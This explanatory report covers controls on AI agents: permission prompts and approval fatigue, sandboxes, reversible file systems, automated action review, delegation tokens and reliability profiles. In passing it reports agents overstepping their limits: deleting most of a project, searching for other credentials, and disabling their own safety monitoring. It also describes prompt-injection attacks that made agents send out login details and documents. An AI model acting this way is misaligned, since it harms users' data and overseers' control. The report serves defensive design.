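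| Typical failure | The employee approves without understanding | The login allows too much, or so little that someone widens it | The agent misreads the request or loses track of an instruction |

A permission prompt stops the agent until the employee approves the action. It protects the records only if the employee can tell what the agent is about to do. The prompt might show only the command that runs the script, with no mention of deletion. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which uninformative prompts played a part. A better prompt would show that the agent is about to permanently delete 1,200 customer records, 300 of them with a current guarantee.

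### How often users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts turned off.

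A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of commands. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, researchers have to plant some among the safe ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

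The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check. But independent research also finds that scrutiny declines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. However, 69.2 per cent were less willing to permit deletion than other actions, so the employee in the example might read the prompt more carefully if it made clear that the agent was about to delete something.

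In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar change among people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and they put less effort into comments. Their approval of code from human programmers fell over the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient. But reviewing code can't replace approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with the company's software even though the customer records were gone.

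### Why frequent prompts protect less

People pay less attention to each prompt when there are more of them, as happens with alerts in hospitals. They also learn from experience that approving is nearly always right. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many users eventually turn off requests for permission. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the user had let the agent act without asking. Others grant standing permission for a type of command, which may cover far more than they realise. Permission to run any Python script, for example, lets the agent do almost anything. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

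Prompts can work much better when they are few and easy to understand. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, and participants should have refused more than a third of them.

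The earlier rule for choosing between blocking, warning and silence shows how much this matters. The rule uses the ratio of the expected harm from letting an action run to the expected benefit lost by blocking it. Asking the user is best when this ratio falls within the range in the last column. Below that range it is better to let the action run, and above it to block the action.

| Reviewers | Bad actions rejected | Good actions rejected | Range where asking is best |
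|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.10 to 2.3 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 3% | 0.22 to 1.12 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.60 to 1.02 |

These ranges are rough. Anthropic gives no separate rejection rate for its testers, so the 3 per cent is the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts overall. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend answering prompts.

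Suppose one proposed deletion in 20 would destroy records that the company needs, and that this would do 100 times as much harm as deleting unneeded records does good. The ratio of expected harm to expected benefit is then 5.3, so the company should block deletions even if its staff are as attentive as Yan's participants. If a backup cuts the harm to ten times the benefit, the ratio falls to 0.53, and asking the employee is the best choice. But once the employee has answered 50 prompts, asking is no better than letting the agent proceed.

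Users could avoid some prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 per cent of excessive actions, yet felt no less in control than the others. Yan assigned some of its members after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

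### Restricting what the agent can reach

A technical restriction works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code, an isolated workspace where the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Each restriction depends on the other, because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it had read, and one with free access to files could change the system to escape the sandbox.

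The agent needs permission less often inside the sandbox because it can do less damage there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent. A user who previously saw 50 prompts would see eight. Many of those would be requests to leave the sandbox, which are more worth reading.

Restricted credentials limit what an agent can do in other systems. In the web version of Claude Code, the real passwords and signing keys stay outside the sandbox. When the agent wants to upload code, a separate program checks the destination before attaching the credential. The company in the example could give its agent a read-only login, so that the agent could list suspected duplicates for the employee to delete. But the company must also keep other logins out of the agent's reach. In one incident recorded by Anthropic, an agent met a login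 error and began searching settings files for other credentials.

Restrictions matter most when users can't judge a permission prompt. Claude Code's typical users are programmers, who can usually read a command. Anthropic did not expect this of people who use Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, so it built Cowork around a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects. But until Anthropic moved part of the agent outside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside it.

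A sandbox doesn't protect anything the agent is allowed to change. It can also block legitimate work, such as running a program's tests, and users who get tired of this may remove the protection. Zhong and colleagues describe someone who turned off delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

An approved connection can also allow more than its designer intended. The Cowork agent had to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent use that connection to send a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry credentials other than the user's.

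Designers can avoid some of these problems by making actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. Agents corrected themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

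YoloFS covers files rather than remote databases, but the company could use the same idea by having the agent work on a copy of the customer records. The employee would then review one list of proposed deletions after the meeting. A copy wouldn't help with irreversible actions, such as sending an email or revealing a password, so those still need a restriction or a prompt beforehand.

### Relying on the agent's judgment

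An agent can also decide for itself when to stop or ask, much as a chatbot decides when to refuse. This requires little set-up and lets the agent consider the context. A good agent would notice that the employee's request was vague and that deletion was permanent, and ask before going further.

In 76 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, however, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 38 it ignored an explicit instruction. In 28 the software had condensed a long session and dropped the instruction from the text available to the model. A better model might follow instructions more reliably, but it can't follow an instruction that is missing from its input.

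Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode in which a second model reviews risky types of action before the agent runs them. This mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The second model receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the review.

In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, a mistake it could also make when a user asks an agent to "tidy".

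The check did far better than people on the planted commands, blocking 937 of 1,053. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A careful expert would probably catch more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The effect of a check also depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. In auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore often means only that the agent has to try again. In one of Yan's groups, an automated reviewer caught all seven excessive actions and referred them to the user, but the participants approved 46 per cent of them.

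Neither the agent nor a second model can reliably block a harmful instruction that appears to come from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid a request to send login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Only a restriction on reading the file that held the details or on contacting the address would have reliably stopped it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This is a reason to put limits where an agent can't change them.

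### Telling other services what the agent may do

Restrictions set on the user's own computer don't limit the permissions an outside service gives the agent. If the agent logs in to a database with an employee's password, the database can't distinguish it from the employee and gives it the same permissions.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people use one account to log in to other services or give an app access to their calendar. The agent would carry three digital documents, called tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it.

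The receiving service checks the tokens before it grants access. In the example, the database could accept the agent's request to read customer records and reject its request to delete them, even though the employee has permission to do both. The service could also adjust its response to the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but not watch video. A patient portal treats the agent as the doctor and gives it the whole record. The agent then produces a diagnosis without the video, adding a general caveat that the doctor overlooks. With information about the agent's limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

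Writing the permission is harder than checking it. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "tidy the database", from limits on resources, such as particular tables or folders. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits exactly, while task limits usually need interpretation. They suggest that users describe what they want in plain language, a model translate it into precise rules about resources, and the user check those rules before they take effect. The user then makes one decision about the whole job instead of dozens about individual commands, though a tired user could still approve bad rules.

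Delegation tokens only help with services that check them, and they don't stop an agent from taking a permitted action that is unwise. If the employee's token allows deletion, the database will delete all 1,200 records. Commercial products also lag behind such proposals. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

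### Agent reliability profiles

A delegation token specifies what an agent may do, but it is not evidence that the agent stays within those limits. Hsu and colleagues propose an agent reliability profile for banks, which is meant to provide this evidence for the limits described earlier, including the requirement that the agent halt, refuse or escalate outside its assessed domain.

A profile for the database agent might let it read records and draft a list of duplicates, but not delete anything. The agent could refuse a request to change the payroll, and escalate if it found customer records in an unfamiliar format. To do either, it has to recognise that it has left its domain, which is difficult in the same way that recognising unfamiliar inputs is difficult for other models. The ban on deletion is more dependable if the agent's login doesn't have permission to delete records.

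Hsu and colleagues grade actions mainly by how easily someone can reverse them. Drafting a document is fully reversible, while moving money is not. On this measure alone, an agent that reads data with no supervision is less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click.

The profile also tests whether human approval is real. To claim that a person approves every important action, a bank must have records showing that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes change or reject what the agent proposes. Displaying a prompt isn't enough. The bank can also insert harmless but incorrect proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve by reflex, the profile has to class the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it needs it.

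The framework has three levels of evidence. At the first, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, which can be enough to reveal that a supposedly read-only agent has a login with write access. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. Hsu and colleagues published the framework as a draft in September 2026, so it has no track record of preventing harm. But a profile's claims are specific enough for a test to disprove, and they lapse when the agent changes in important ways. If an administrator later gave the database agent permission to delete records, the company would need a new profile before relying on the agent again.
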